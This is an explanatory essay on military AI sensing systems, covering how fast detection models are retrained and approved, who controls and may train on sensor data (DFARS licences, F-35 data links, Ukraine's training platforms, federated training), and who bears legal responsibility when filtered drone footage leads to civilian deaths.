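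A benchmark test might take only seconds, so even a five-minute cycle can include one. It would show whether the update had damaged the recognition of familiar sounds, as happened to some of the person detectors that Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained. It would not reveal the trawler mistake, because the benchmark was made before anyone had heard that engine. Shadow mode could reveal it if the trawler came past again and someone identified it by eye. Shadow mode is much weaker at revealing missed submarines. If a submarine passes every few weeks, running both models side by side for a day gives almost no evidence about misses.

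### Who approves an update

According to Hellander, an operator approves the new model. Lockheed Martin's announcement doesn't name anyone who approved the updates in Hawaii. Domino's accounts of AMMO don't name an approver either, although they often refer to governance and credit the software tools with handling much of it. A tool can record an approval and block a model that lacks one, but a person must have the authority to give that approval.

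The U.S. Navy wants the person who determines risk to be closer to the fighting. Its new strategy is meant to "push risk determinations to the lowest level", according to its *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026). DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) adds that the Navy is to set up an AI War Council by the end of December 2026, which will approve in advance some wartime changes to the authority to deploy AI. The Pentagon's AI strategy memo, as Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarizes it, also calls for a "wartime approach" to removing "blockers" in several areas, including test, evaluation and certification.

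There is a decent case for approving updates low in the chain of command. The crew of a mine-hunting vehicle knows the local water, and a committee in Washington that takes a month to approve a six-day update loses most of the gain in speed. But the Navy's main yardstick for the new strategy is "mean time to effect", which, as GovCIO's *Navy CTO* explains, tracks how fast data become battlefield outcomes. That measure alone would rank a bad update above a good one that arrived three days later.

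A workable compromise would let the crew approve additions, such as one new sound, if the benchmark results don't get worse. Any change that lowers those results, removes a label or alters what the platform deletes would go to someone who has time to examine it and doesn't urgently need the update.

### Do engineers now command?

An engineer who retrains a model during an operation changes what every vehicle in the fleet will report the next day. She may not know where the vehicles are or which ships depend on them. One could easily conclude from this that engineers now make command decisions.

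For much of their work, engineers only carry out a requirement. For example, the navy specifies that the software must find 90 percent of mines, the engineers deliver a model that does, and a commander decides whether to send ships through the channel.

It fails where the requirement leaves a choice open. Suppose the test set contains 80 mines of a familiar type and 20 of a new one, and two models both meet the requirement:

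| | Familiar mines found | New mines found | All mines found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| Model B | 80 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 90% |

If the enemy has laid only the new type of mine, model A should find about 90 percent of them and model B only half. An engineer who picks model B because it runs faster makes the search far more dangerous but still complies with the specification. Rapid retraining will leave engineers with more choices that the specification doesn't settle, because requirements take years to write and a model may be retrained for a mine first found last week.

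Even so, it is more accurate to say that the commander's decision was made without her than to call the engineer's choice a command decision. The engineer ordered no mission and accepted no risk on anyone's behalf, and she probably thought of the choice as technical. Showing the table to the commander or her staff returns the choice to the commander. Engineers therefore have a duty to report such trade-offs, whatever their legal liability.

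The term "the engineer" is also a little misleading. On AMMO, according to Domino, three contractor teams worked with products from several companies, and the platform limited what each team could access. Those limits protect sensitive data, but they could also mean that one team notices the weakness against new mines while another chooses the model.

### Fewer analysts, more engineers

Military Times describes AMMO as an effort to make mine detection faster, more accurate and less dependent on sailors. A speaker quoted by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, expects better sensors, computing and AI to reduce the time spent on post-mission analysis. The Navy is to plan for twice as many qualified data engineers, data scientists and AI engineers by the last quarter of fiscal 2029 (July to September 2029), DefenseScoop reports, but there is no matching target for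 people who can read sonar images.

There is little direct evidence that analysts lose skill. Wood and Rebera list "deskilling" among the concerns about autonomous systems, but they cite other authors for it and do not measure it themselves. The loss is plausible, because an analyst who sees only what the software has picked out stops seeing ordinary seabed, and it is hard to recognize something odd without a good memory of what is normal. But much of the old work was looking at empty sand for hours, and it is not clear that all of those hours taught analysts much.

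Armed forces have a practical reason to find out, because retraining the software also depends on people who can identify sounds themselves. In Hawaii, operators had to identify an unfamiliar sound before SensorMAX could learn it, and Hellander's sequence also relies on a person to label the examples. If the next generation of operators learns what a submarine sounds like mainly from the software's reports, their labels will tend to repeat the software's mistakes.

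One remedy would be to have analysts occasionally search a mission's complete recording without the software's marks. This would keep them in practice and give engineers examples of mines the software missed, which they need to retrain it.

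## Who owns and controls the data

An analyst can search a mission's complete recording only if someone kept it and lets her open it. Different people and companies usually control different uses of the recording, so knowing who owns it doesn't settle whether she can search it. More useful questions are who can see, alter, delete, and share the raw data, who can train models on them, and who can inspect the software that processed them.

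Suppose that a battalion flies the drone over the road at dusk, that a contractor built it, and that its reports go to another brigade's headquarters. The powers might be divided like this:

| Power | Who can use it | What the headquarters can do |
|---|---|---|
| See the raw data | The battalion, until the recorder overwrites them | Ask for a copy |
| Alter them | The contractor's engineers, who wrote the correction and compression software | Nothing |
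| Delete them | The software by default, and the operator | Ask the battalion to keep them |
| Share them | The battalion's commander, within secrecy rules | Pass on the report |
| Train models on them | The army if it kept them, the contractor if its contract allows it | Send back corrected labels |
| Inspect the software | The contractor, and the army as far as its contract allows | Almost nothing |

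The headquarters must act on the report but can do little more than make requests. Even if the army as a whole owns the drone, the recorder and every picture, it may be unable to find out why the software applied the label "military vehicle".

### What the contract gives the government

In the United States, the power to inspect depends largely on the DFARS, the Defense Department's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. Its standard clauses treat technical data and software separately. The clause reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Rights in Technical Data* (2023) defines technical data as recorded scientific or technical information, such as drawings, test results and software manuals, but not the software itself.

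The contractor normally keeps ownership of both and gives the government a licence. How much the licence allows depends mainly on who paid for the development, as Bureauify's *Intellectual Property*, a guide for contractors, explains for technical data. In simplified form:

| Who paid | Licence | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Unlimited rights | Use, change and release the material for any purpose |
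| Both | Government purpose rights | Use it freely and give it to other firms, but only for government work |
| Contractor | Limited rights (data) or restricted rights (software) | Mostly use it in-house |

Commercial software usually comes with the seller's ordinary licence. According to Bureauify, data produced under the government's small-business research programme is protected for 20 years, during which the government may not release it outside the government without permission. Engineers may replace a model every six days, so the protection can last long after the model is out of use.

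The Department of Defense recently rewrote this part of the rules in its *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, a "class deviation" that stays in force until the department rescinds it or writes it into the regulations. The familiar clauses are still in use. According to PolicyRisk's *Defense Department Reviews Technical Data Rights Paperwork*, a 2026 notice cites them in requiring contractors to mark restricted material and keep records that justify each restriction. The government can challenge a marking it doubts.

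However, a licence covers only what the contractor delivers. If nobody ordered the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the training images or the test results, the government may have broad rights in files it never received. The small-business clause in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rights in Other Than Commercial Technical Data* (2025) excludes databases from "computer software". Weights are a large file of numbers that a program reads, so they could arguably count in law as part of the program, as a database or as other technical data. A buyer can avoid this dispute by listing the weights by name in the contract.

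The drone's maker may not have the model's internals either, if it bought the model from another firm. A clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) allows such a subcontractor to deliver restricted data directly to the government, without going through the main contractor. Under the same clause, the main contractor can't use its supplier's rights as an excuse for not meeting its own obligations to the government. So if the contract requires an explanation of wrong identifications, the drone's maker has to obtain one.

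A government that has the files may still lack people who can examine them. Bringing in outside experts used to be difficult because the government could not release data it held under limited rights to government support contractors, as vLex's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplements* explains. The law firm Foster Garvey describes later rules that may let such contractors see another firm's restricted data and software.

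Contractors have a reasonable case for these limits. A firm that paid for its own model would have little reason to offer it to an army that could hand it to a competitor. Reading the weights also rarely explains an individual mistake. An investigator would usually learn more by running the exact version of the model on the original pictures, and then on similar ones, to see what changes the label. She needs a working copy of that version and permission to test it, and a contractor can provide both without giving up its source code. She also needs the original pictures, which the contractor can't supply if the drone deleted them.

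### May the contractor train on the footage?

The DFARS clauses mainly cover what a contractor develops or delivers. Video that soldiers film with their own drone is neither, so a licence for the drone's software doesn't determine whether the contractor may train models on the video. If a company flies the drone as a service, it may hold the recordings itself, and the army then needs a contract term to get them.

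In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to prevent vendors from training commercially available AI on non-public government data without explicit consent. Its memorandum exempts national security systems, which include most of the equipment described here. Whether vendors may train AI on military sensor data therefore depends on secrecy rules and on each contract.

Training a model on the army's footage can benefit both sides. The contractor gets images it could not collect itself, and the army gets a model trained on the roads it uses. But even if the contractor deletes the footage when the contract ends, it still has the trained model and may sell it to another country. Before handing over any footage, the army should settle whether the contractor can do this, whether the army receives the improved model, and whether it can still test the old one.

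### F-35 partners and the United States

Allies who fly American aircraft face the same questions with less bargaining power. The F-35's original support system, ALIS, managed maintenance, spare parts and much of the planning around each flight, and sent data from every operator to the United States. Partner countries objected that they had the right to withhold some of the data. In 2018 the Pentagon ordered a tool from Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's maker, that would let these countries review and block messages. Citing Defense Department documents, Insinna (2019) reported in *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here’s why they didn’t* that two partners had threatened to leave because of problems with the programme.

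A system called ODIN has since replaced ALIS. *Kako lahko ZDA "izklopijo" danska letala F-35* (2026), a Slovene news article about Denmark's dependence on the United States, describes ODIN as faster and less centralized. It also quotes the writer Abraham Abrams, who argues that ALIS could have shown the Americans when, where and how a partner's aircraft flew, and could have cut a customer off from software fixes. The article gives no example of either happening. According to the article, only Britain and Israel have enough access to the source code to operate the aircraft with much independence.

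The public record doesn't establish which ODIN messages still go to the United States or which of them Denmark can stop, even though the system is described as "less centralized." The question has become more urgent because President Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland. Six of them are F-35 customers, according to FlightGlobal's *The last globalized fighter*.

In April 2026, Lockheed Martin and the British defence ministry routed simulated F-35 data through Britain's own command network to army weapons, according to Military Embedded Systems' *F-35 interoperability with ground systems demonstrated by Lockheed Martin* (2026). If the link works with real aircraft, it will help British forces use what the F-35 detects, but it won't limit what the aircraft's support system sends elsewhere.

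On-board AI adds a further dependence. In a recent test flight in Nevada, a model built and trained by Lockheed Martin identified sources of radio and radar signals and showed its own identifications on the pilot's display. Engineers then labelled new signal sources with an automated tool, retrained the model within minutes and loaded it for the next flight. A partner wanting the same service would have to give its recordings to whoever retrains the model, or do the retraining itself. Recordings of signals near its borders also reveal where its aircraft have been collecting them. The company's statement describes a demonstration, not equipment in service, and gives no terms for partners.

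### Ukraine's terms

Ukraine holds data that its allies want. The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage* reports that in January 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, called the data one of the country's "cards" in negotiations. His ministry now offers partners the right to train models on the data but keeps most other powers over it.

An earlier arrangement, the Dataroom, mainly served Ukrainian firms. It is a secure environment, built with the American software company Palantir, where firms can train and check their models (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). By June more than 100 firms had access, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software*, but the public releases don't specify the data rights or commercial terms.

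In March the cabinet opened a second route to the data, which is also available to foreign partners. Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026) quotes the prime minister's promise of model training "without granting direct access to sensitive databases". The platform, Avengers Labs, holds 5 million annotated frames, mostly from DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, companies sign a licence with the ministry and may not have owners or managers with Russian ties, own businesses in Russia, be under sanctions or operate in occupied territory.

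Britain became the first foreign partner in August 2026. A month later its defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports the terms:

- Ukraine removes identifying details and delays release, to protect soldiers who are still fighting.
- The companies work inside a secure perimeter.
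- They can't download the underlying dataset.

A British company can therefore train a model on pictures that it can't take outside the perimeter. If the model later classifies a bus as an armoured carrier, the company would need Ukraine's help to check whether a mislabelled picture was the cause. Ukraine can end the company's access at any time, but this doesn't undo the training of a model that has already left the perimeter. The announcements are much less clear about the models than about the pictures, and don't specify who may sell a model or whether Ukraine may inspect it. In March, Macaulay (2026) wrote in *How Ukraine is transforming its battlefield data* that the price was also unclear, though he expected Ukraine to remain "the landlord of the data".

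Ukraine also controls what the models can learn, because its staff choose and label the frames. Macaulay cites an estimate that the country had gathered about 2 million hours of battlefield video by late 2024. At 25 frames a second, that is 180 billion frames, about 36,000 for every annotated frame on the platform. The ministry's list of what the frames show includes tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. A partner that needs software to recognize civilians would have to check whether anyone labelled them.

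Some uses of the data are far from the front. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* describes a pilot project that uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors. The first installation is meant to protect a British defence site from "protestors and hostile actors", and prisons and railways may follow. Guarding a base is a legitimate purpose, but a model trained on data about soldiers in a war may make different mistakes when it monitors demonstrators at a fence. Whoever decides where the data is shared therefore also decides who else may be affected by those mistakes.

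### Data that nobody looks at

Privacy rules for intelligence agencies usually apply once an agency "collects" information. If a drone's software discards a frame before anyone looks at it, it is unclear whether anyone collected it.

For decades, U.S. rules mostly did not count automated processing of data as collection. The Intercept (2014) quotes an official handbook on the older Defense Department rule, which treated information as "collected" only after an intelligence employee had received it for use in official duties and had taken a further step with it. Under that rule, software could have filtered data for years without the data counting as "collected".

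The manual DoDM 5240.01 governs how the Department of Defense's intelligence components handle information about U.S. persons, chiefly citizens and permanent residents. Since August 2016, information has counted as collected when a component receives it, and U.S. Indo-Pacific Command explains that receipt triggers the protections. A Department of Defense fact sheet (2016) lists this new definition among the key changes.

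One exception matters a great deal for on-board processing. The definition leaves out information that "only momentarily passes through a computer system", as Defense One (2016) reports. Privacy advocates objected that this starts the clock too late, because it could exclude e-mail contents and other data that pass through briefly. The exception gives no number of seconds. Applied to a drone that belongs to an intelligence component, it probably works out like this:

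- A frame that spends a thirtieth of a second in the detector's memory has only passed through.
- A frame that stays on the recorder for 20 minutes is hard to call momentary, especially if an operator could have played it back.
- A label that reaches an analyst has been received and therefore collected, even if the frame behind it is gone.

If the drone belongs to an ordinary combat unit, the manual may not apply until an intelligence component receives data from it. Signals intelligence has its own rules on collection, processing and retention, which the Department of Defense (2021) released in an annex.

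Once a component has collected information about a U.S. person, it must promptly evaluate whether it may keep the information permanently. It generally has up to five years to do this, or up to 25 if it collected the information incidentally while watching someone outside the United States. These limits set no minimum, so a drone's recorder can overwrite its video every 20 minutes without violating them.

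Fast deletion often protects privacy best, but it could also destroy frames showing that someone killed on the road was unarmed, which may be the worst outcome for his family. The manual gives little protection to most such families, since few people on a foreign road are U.S. persons. To address both concerns, an armed force could keep the footage for a fixed period and lock it so that investigators can open it but analysts can't browse it.

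### Training without moving the footage

Federated training is a technical way to separate the power to train from the power to see. A central server sends a copy of the model to each site. Each site trains its copy on its own data and returns only the changes to the model's numbers, while the footage stays where it is. The server averages the changes, usually giving more weight to sites with more data, and sends out the new model. With two sites, each number in the model changes by

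(*n*₁/*n*) × change₁ + (*n*₂/*n*) × change₂

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of examples at each site and *n* is their total.

Processing footage where it is collected appeals to armed forces because the files are large and often secret. A Booz Allen Hamilton executive told Munoz that "the trick" is to get results back to a central node without sending all the data. Hellander, of Scaleout, told TechRadar that the most useful data are often the hardest to move.

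Each site keeps control of its data but gives up some control of its model. Suppose a mine-hunting unit in the Baltic has 900 sonar images and one in the Gulf has 100. Training on the Baltic images would raise one of the model's parameters by 0.20, while training on the Gulf images would lower it by 0.40. The server weights each change by the unit's share of the images and computes 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.14, so the Gulf unit receives a model in which the parameter has risen, although its own images would have lowered it. Whoever sets the weights can change this result, for example by counting the two units equally, and so has power over both units' models without seeing any of their images.

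The model updates that sites send can also leak information. In laboratory tests, researchers have reconstructed training images from them, though this is harder when a site combines many images before sending an update. Hellander accepts that the updates still need to be secured, validated and audited. Auditing is hard because the server can't see the images behind an update. If a careless or hostile site labels school buses as armoured carriers, the central engineers may notice only that the model performs worse on their own test set.

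Federated training also makes it harder to investigate a wrong identification. Engineers may want to know which training examples caused the error, and those may be held at a dozen sites in several countries, each free to delete its footage. Federated training gives each owner more privacy than Ukraine's arrangement, in which everyone trains in one place that the ministry controls, but it means that nobody can see all the training data. It suits allies who would otherwise share nothing, provided they agree beforehand how long each will keep its training data and who may ask to see them.

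### Who can stop the deletion?

These rights are of little use if the footage is gone, so for any platform it matters who can order the originals kept and whether that person can reach the platform in time.

The drone over the road keeps only its last 20 minutes of video. Suppose its message reaches the headquarters 2 minutes after it filmed the vehicle. The officer there takes 5 minutes to compare the message with other reports and begin to doubt it, then 4 to find out which battalion flies the drone. The battalion's commander takes 6 minutes to agree, and the operator needs 2 to send a command that protects the footage from being overwritten. That makes 19 minutes, one minute before the footage would be lost. The footage is saved only if the contractor built in that command and nobody is jamming the link.

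Someone other than the enemy may also restrict the link. In *The F-35's Software Dependencies*, Marinero writes that Ukrainian forces reported in October 2026 that their Starshield satellite terminals no longer worked above roughly 160 kilometres an hour, which disrupted fast drones. Reports differed on whether the White House, the Pentagon or Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX built the network, was responsible for the limit. A commander with full authority over a drone can therefore lose contact with it because of a decision made in another country.

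Hellander's design for lost links doesn't solve this problem either. A disconnected system stores its detections and telemetry until the link returns, but it may not keep the images that produced those detections.

The platform can often store a longer recording. At 4.5 megabits per second, the rate of the old Predator link, 20 minutes of video takes up about 675 megabytes, and a 64-gigabyte memory card would hold more than 31 hours. Uncorrected detector readings need far more space, so the platform might keep those only for the seconds around each report.

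The army can also give the order in advance. It could let any headquarters that receives a report hold the footage it was based on for a day without asking the battalion's commander. It could also require the drone to lock the footage around each detection until a person releases it, which would work even with the link down. But if the software misses the vehicle, there is no detection to trigger the hold, and the footage survives only if the recorder has enough storage to keep it until someone realizes it matters.

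## Who answers in law

If nobody stops the deletion in time, a court may lack footage it needs. Suppose a drone films a yard at the edge of a town, where a truck with a rocket launcher is parked and nine people are asleep under an awning thirty metres away. The on-board filter cuts the picture into tiles, keeps the tile with the launcher and discards the others, because its engineers gave it no label for people. Headquarters gets a position, a score and a small picture of the truck. A commander sees no sign of civilians and approves a strike, which kills all nine. By the time anyone asks about them, the recorder has overwritten the video.

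The launcher was real, so this was an attack on a military target. The law of armed conflict permits such an attack even if civilians die, unless the civilian harm that could be expected was excessive compared with the military advantage. The commander expected no civilian harm, so the nine deaths alone don't prove a violation. Someone has to show that a person or a state knew about the people under the awning, or should have found out.

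### Which rules bind whom

Treaties bind the states that joined them. Customary law, which grows out of general practice that states accept as law, binds the others too. National law determines whom a court can convict or order to pay. Officers and scholars have proposed further duties concerning military AI, but these bind nobody until a state adopts them.

The main treaty on attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which mostly covers wars between states. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The Rome Statute set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals. Several of the states with the most drones are not parties to one or both treaties.

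| State | Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Australia, Ukraine | Party | Party |
| China, Russia | Party | Not a party |
| United States, Iran, Pakistan | Signed, never ratified | Not a party |
| Israel, India, Turkey | Never signed | Not a party |

A state that hasn't joined Protocol I is still bound by some of the duties in it. At a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021), an Israeli military speaker, speaking in a personal capacity, said it is widely accepted that customary law requires certain precautions before an attack, but that states disagree about how closely it matches the Protocol's wording. The ICC can also try citizens of a non-member state for crimes committed on a member's territory, though the United States rejects this power.

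### The state

*Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions of 1949 (Article 91)*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), makes a party to the conflict responsible for all acts of persons in its armed forces and requires it to pay compensation "if the case demands". The International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts rules of international law, cites this article in a commentary excerpted by the ICRC. According to the commentary, a state is responsible for its officials' acts even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. So the state would still be responsible if the operator had switched the filter on over a town where her orders forbade it.

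The ICRC describes states as "strictly responsible" for their forces. A state can't disown its soldiers' conduct, but a claimant still has to prove that the soldiers broke a rule. In the case of the yard, the claimant would have to show that the armed forces omitted a precaution they could have taken.

The claimant can bring a claim against the state without finding one guilty person. Suppose army engineers left out the label for people, a purchasing officer accepted the small recorder, and the commander approved the strike without a second look. Each may have acted reasonably on what they knew, but all three acts are attributable to the state, and the claimant can argue that the engineers' knowledge is too. As Diakonia explains, state responsibility exists in parallel with individual criminal responsibility, so acquitting the commander wouldn't end the claim.

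A state answers for a contractor that acts on its instructions or under its direction or control, which could well include a company that flies the drone for the army. Careless testing by a company that sold the filter years earlier probably isn't an act of the state, though the state still answers for its own decision to use the filter.

Bereaved families may get little from any of this. According to the ICRC, humanitarian law gives individual victims of violations no right to compensation, although human rights law requires states to compensate victims directly for a growing number of violations. States can also pay without a finding of fault. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people, the United States paid the passengers' estates but made a point of not admitting wrongdoing, as a concurring judge recalled in the Ninth Circuit's *Koohi v. United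 States* (1992).

### The commander and the planners

Article 48 of the Protocol contains the basic rule, which Queguiner summarizes as a duty to distinguish civilians from combatants and to attack only military objectives. Article 57 applies this rule to those who plan or decide on an attack, who must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimize civilian deaths, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

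States usually read "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including the military circumstances. If the launcher was about to fire at a city, the commander may have had two minutes and no other sensor. If the launcher had been parked there since the morning, she could have sent a second drone, or asked the battalion for the full frame before the recorder overwrote it. A prosecutor or claimant would have to identify such a step and show that there was time to take it.

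The commander would argue in her defence that the law judges her on the information available when she decided. This idea goes back to the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. The tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have believed at the time that the destruction was necessary. U.S. military lawyers call this the Rendulic rule. Under it, a court cannot use the nine deaths to prove what the commander should have seen in a picture of a truck.

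But "available" covers more than what was on her screen. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that commanders base their decisions on information from all sources that is reasonably available to them. A full frame that she could have obtained by calling the battalion was arguably reasonably available, at least until the recorder overwrote it.

An Australian officer proposes in The Cove that the legal adviser ask five questions before a strike that AI recommends. One is whether the target can be distinguished as lawful on evidence independent of the AI. Another is whether the strike is still proportionate given the estimate of civilian harm. In the yard, the picture of the truck might satisfy the first question, though it too passed through the filter. The second question doesn't help if the estimate draws on the same filtered report. A better version would have the adviser also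 ask whether anything the commander relies on could have shown people if they were there.

### What good faith requires when the originals are gone

Major Timothy McCullough, the U.S. Army lawyer who discussed the mislabelled school bus, has the most developed argument on how much a commander must check. His article for the Lieber Institute starts from the U.S. Defense Department's Law of War Manual, which requires decisions "made in good faith" and based on the information available. It goes roughly like this:

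1. The Manual doesn't define good faith, but a commander must at least consider the information reasonably available to her.
2. Deliberate ignorance of a system's risks or limits therefore seems to fall short.
3. Software changes with use and with updates, so tests from before the war can't settle the matter for good.
4. A commander who relies on the software must therefore have someone check some of its inputs and outputs, and must act on what the checks find.

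McCullough compares this to the old "one bite rule", under which a dog's owner can't claim to be unaware of the danger once the dog has bitten someone. He adds that the comparison doesn't excuse a commander's first war crime. He also suggests that spot checks may be a "corollary duty" to the Rendulic rule, so that commanders the rule protects when information is unavailable would also have to verify some of the information they do have.

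This reading of good faith is convincing, but it is one officer's personal view. The Manual is a national document, and neither it nor any treaty specifies how many inputs someone must check. A commander in a country with different guidance would have to reach the same conclusion by interpreting the word "feasible", which is possible but less direct.

The argument is hardest to apply when the platform deletes its original data. McCullough wants each result to come with a reference to the raw data, but in the case of the yard that reference would lead to an overwritten file. If every drone in the fleet deletes what its filter rejects, an auditor can't check past reports either, and the commander could truthfully say that nothing else was available.

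Two parts of the argument survive. The first is the audit of a sample, provided that some drones keep everything. If the filter loses the people in one scene out of ten, the chance that 30 stored scenes with people reveal no failure at all is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

A check of 30 scenes would therefore catch the problem about 96 percent of the time, and it might take an analyst an afternoon. The commander would then know how far to trust the next report, though not who was in this yard.

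The other part doesn't depend on footage. A commander who knows that the filter has no label for people can't in good faith treat a report that mentions no people as evidence that the yard is empty. Unless the launcher is about to fire, she has to look again by other means, or at least assume that a yard at the edge of a town may have people in it. So the most useful thing anyone could have given her was one sentence in a briefing saying that the filter doesn't label people. If nobody told her, she has a fairly good defence, and the question becomes why the people who supplied the filter didn't tell her.

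The Rendulic rule would mostly let an armed force protect individual commanders by deleting more data. It is a much weaker excuse for the state, which chose the recorder and could have bought more storage. It would be odd if an army could make a precaution impossible and then use that as a defence. A state might reply that Article 57 applies to those who plan or decide on an attack, not to those who buy a recorder in peacetime. But the same article requires "constant care" for civilians throughout military operations, and the decision to fly with that recorder over a town is part of an operation.

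### Are known error rates a warning?

A general who never saw the report may still be responsible for those who acted on it. Article 87 of the Protocol requires commanders to prevent breaches by the people under them and, where necessary, to suppress and report them, as the ICRC summarizes it. Article 86, which appears in full in the ICRC's *Article 86* (1977), deals with superiors who fail to act. A superior doesn't escape responsibility for a subordinate's breach if

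- he knew of it, or had information that should have enabled him to conclude that the subordinate was committing it or was going to, and
- he didn't take all feasible measures within his power to prevent or punish it.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute words the test for military commanders differently, making them liable if they knew or "should have known". The ICRC considers the two wordings essentially the same, but judges have not always agreed. In the Čelebići case, over crimes in a Bosnian prison camp, the appeal judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal refused to punish a superior merely for failing to seek out information. An ICC chamber later read "should have known" as requiring commanders to be more active in seeking information. If the ICC's reading is right, a general who never asks for his filter's error rates runs a greater risk of liability than he would under the older test.

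Suppose the general did ask, and learned that one in every hundred reports showing no civilians is wrong. For a single strike, that is a 1 percent chance of people nobody expects. But if he oversees 200 such strikes and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one hits a place with unreported civilians is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

He can be nearly certain that it will happen somewhere, while each of his commanders can reasonably think it won't happen to her.

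Even so, the error rate alone probably doesn't give the general the notice that Article 86 requires. The rule concerns what he knew about his subordinates. Software is not a subordinate and can't commit a breach. If his commanders take every feasible precaution and civilians still die, there is no breach for him to prevent.

This changes if the general also learns how the commanders use the reports. Suppose an audit finds that three recent strikes killed people whom the filter had removed from the data, and that the targeting staff still read "no civilians shown" as "no civilians present". The staff is then failing to take a feasible precaution, and the general knows it. McCullough's point about commanders who ignore patterns of misidentification fits this case much better than one in which he knows only a percentage.

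The general could then be in breach of the Protocol without being a war criminal. Médecins Sans Frontières warns against confusing a commander's duties under humanitarian law with the ICC's rules, since a commander can violate those duties without committing a war crime under the ICC's rules. Article 28 applies only if the subordinates committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction, and a careless targeting staff may not have committed one. National laws also vary. In an older guide, the Case Matrix Network counted at least 16 ICC members that had adopted all or many of Article 28's requirements for military commanders, and at least 50 other states that had some provision to punish superiors for failing to act.

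The trial judges in the Čelebići case held that international law can't oblige a superior to do the impossible, and they limited the duty to measures within his "material possibility", as the Case Matrix Network quotes them. The general can't recover the overwritten video, but he can order that the drones keep whole frames from now on, ban strikes based only on filtered reports, or ban the filter's use over towns. If he does none of these and the same thing happens again, he'll find it hard to argue that he was powerless to prevent it.

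### The operator

The operator's criminal liability depends mostly on what she knew and intended. Suppose she had the live video for a few seconds, saw the nine people and sent the report without mentioning them. The ICC generally requires intent and knowledge. For a strike on a real launcher, the prosecutor would have to prove that she knew the civilian deaths would be clearly excessive compared with the overall military advantage. If the launcher was about to hit a city, she might not have committed that crime. If it was an empty wreck and she knew it, she might have, and the commander's innocence wouldn't protect her, because the Rome Statute also covers people who commit a crime through someone else.

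An operator who suspects that the filter drops people but carries on acts recklessly rather than intentionally, which usually isn't enough for an ICC conviction. Protocol I makes wilfully attacking civilians a grave breach, and according to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, "wilfully" includes recklessness. This could matter if the "launcher" had been a bus and the operator had passed on a label she seriously doubted. It matters less in the yard, because the Protocol requires knowledge for an attack on a real target that causes excessive harm.

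If an operator honestly but mistakenly believed that an empty report meant an empty yard, her mistake normally rules out a crime of intent. She may still be liable under national military law if she was trained to check and neglected to. In the United States, dereliction of duty covers negligence as well as deliberate neglect. The charge requires that someone assigned her the duty, for example through a written instruction to look at the full frame before sending a report.

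### Engineers and companies in criminal court

The engineer who left out the label for people knew more about this danger than anyone else involved. She could have documented the danger in a minute, and her choice affected every strike that relied on the filter. These are reasonable grounds for wanting criminal law to apply to her.

International law can already hold suppliers criminally responsible in extreme cases. In 1946 a British military court convicted two men whose firm had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz, because they knew what the camp used it for. The Rome Statute covers anyone who provides the means for a crime in order to facilitate it. An engineer who tuned a filter to hide civilians, so that an army could bomb them and deny having seen them, would fit this description.

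The engineer of the yard is not criminally liable, because nobody else committed a crime that she could have assisted, and she had no purpose of assisting one. Her employer cannot be tried at the International Criminal Court, which tries only natural persons.

A war crime needs a link to an armed conflict, so the timing of her work is another obstacle to prosecution. She can argue that she finished the filter in peacetime, for a reconnaissance drone, with no particular war in mind. A prosecutor could answer that her work took effect during the war, and this answer is stronger when engineers keep retraining the model during the fighting. Someone who ships an update every six days and reads the incident reports can't claim to have finished before the war. Even then, she would need to have known about a crime, and an unintended error isn't a crime.

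Stretching criminal law to cover ordinary mistakes also has a practical drawback. Engineers who fear prosecution for a known weakness may stop writing weaknesses down, and the commander needs that record. Punishing concealment makes more sense than punishing error. National law could make it an offence to hide failed tests or to certify a test that nobody ran.

Khachatryan, in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, proposes linking each stage of a system's life, from data collection to review after use, to identifiable people and recording their names in the system's logs. This would make it much easier to find the engineer, but it wouldn't create an offence for which a court could convict her. In a large team, it might only produce a long list of names.

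### Suing in the United States

Civil courts can award money without proof of intent, so the families might prefer to sue. In the United States, their first obstacle would be sovereign immunity. The federal government allows many negligence claims against itself but excludes those that arise from combatant activities in wartime. In *Koohi*, relatives of some of those who died on the Iranian airliner sued the government for negligence and the makers of the ship's Aegis air defence system for design defects. The Ninth Circuit held that courts could hear such a case but dismissed both claims.

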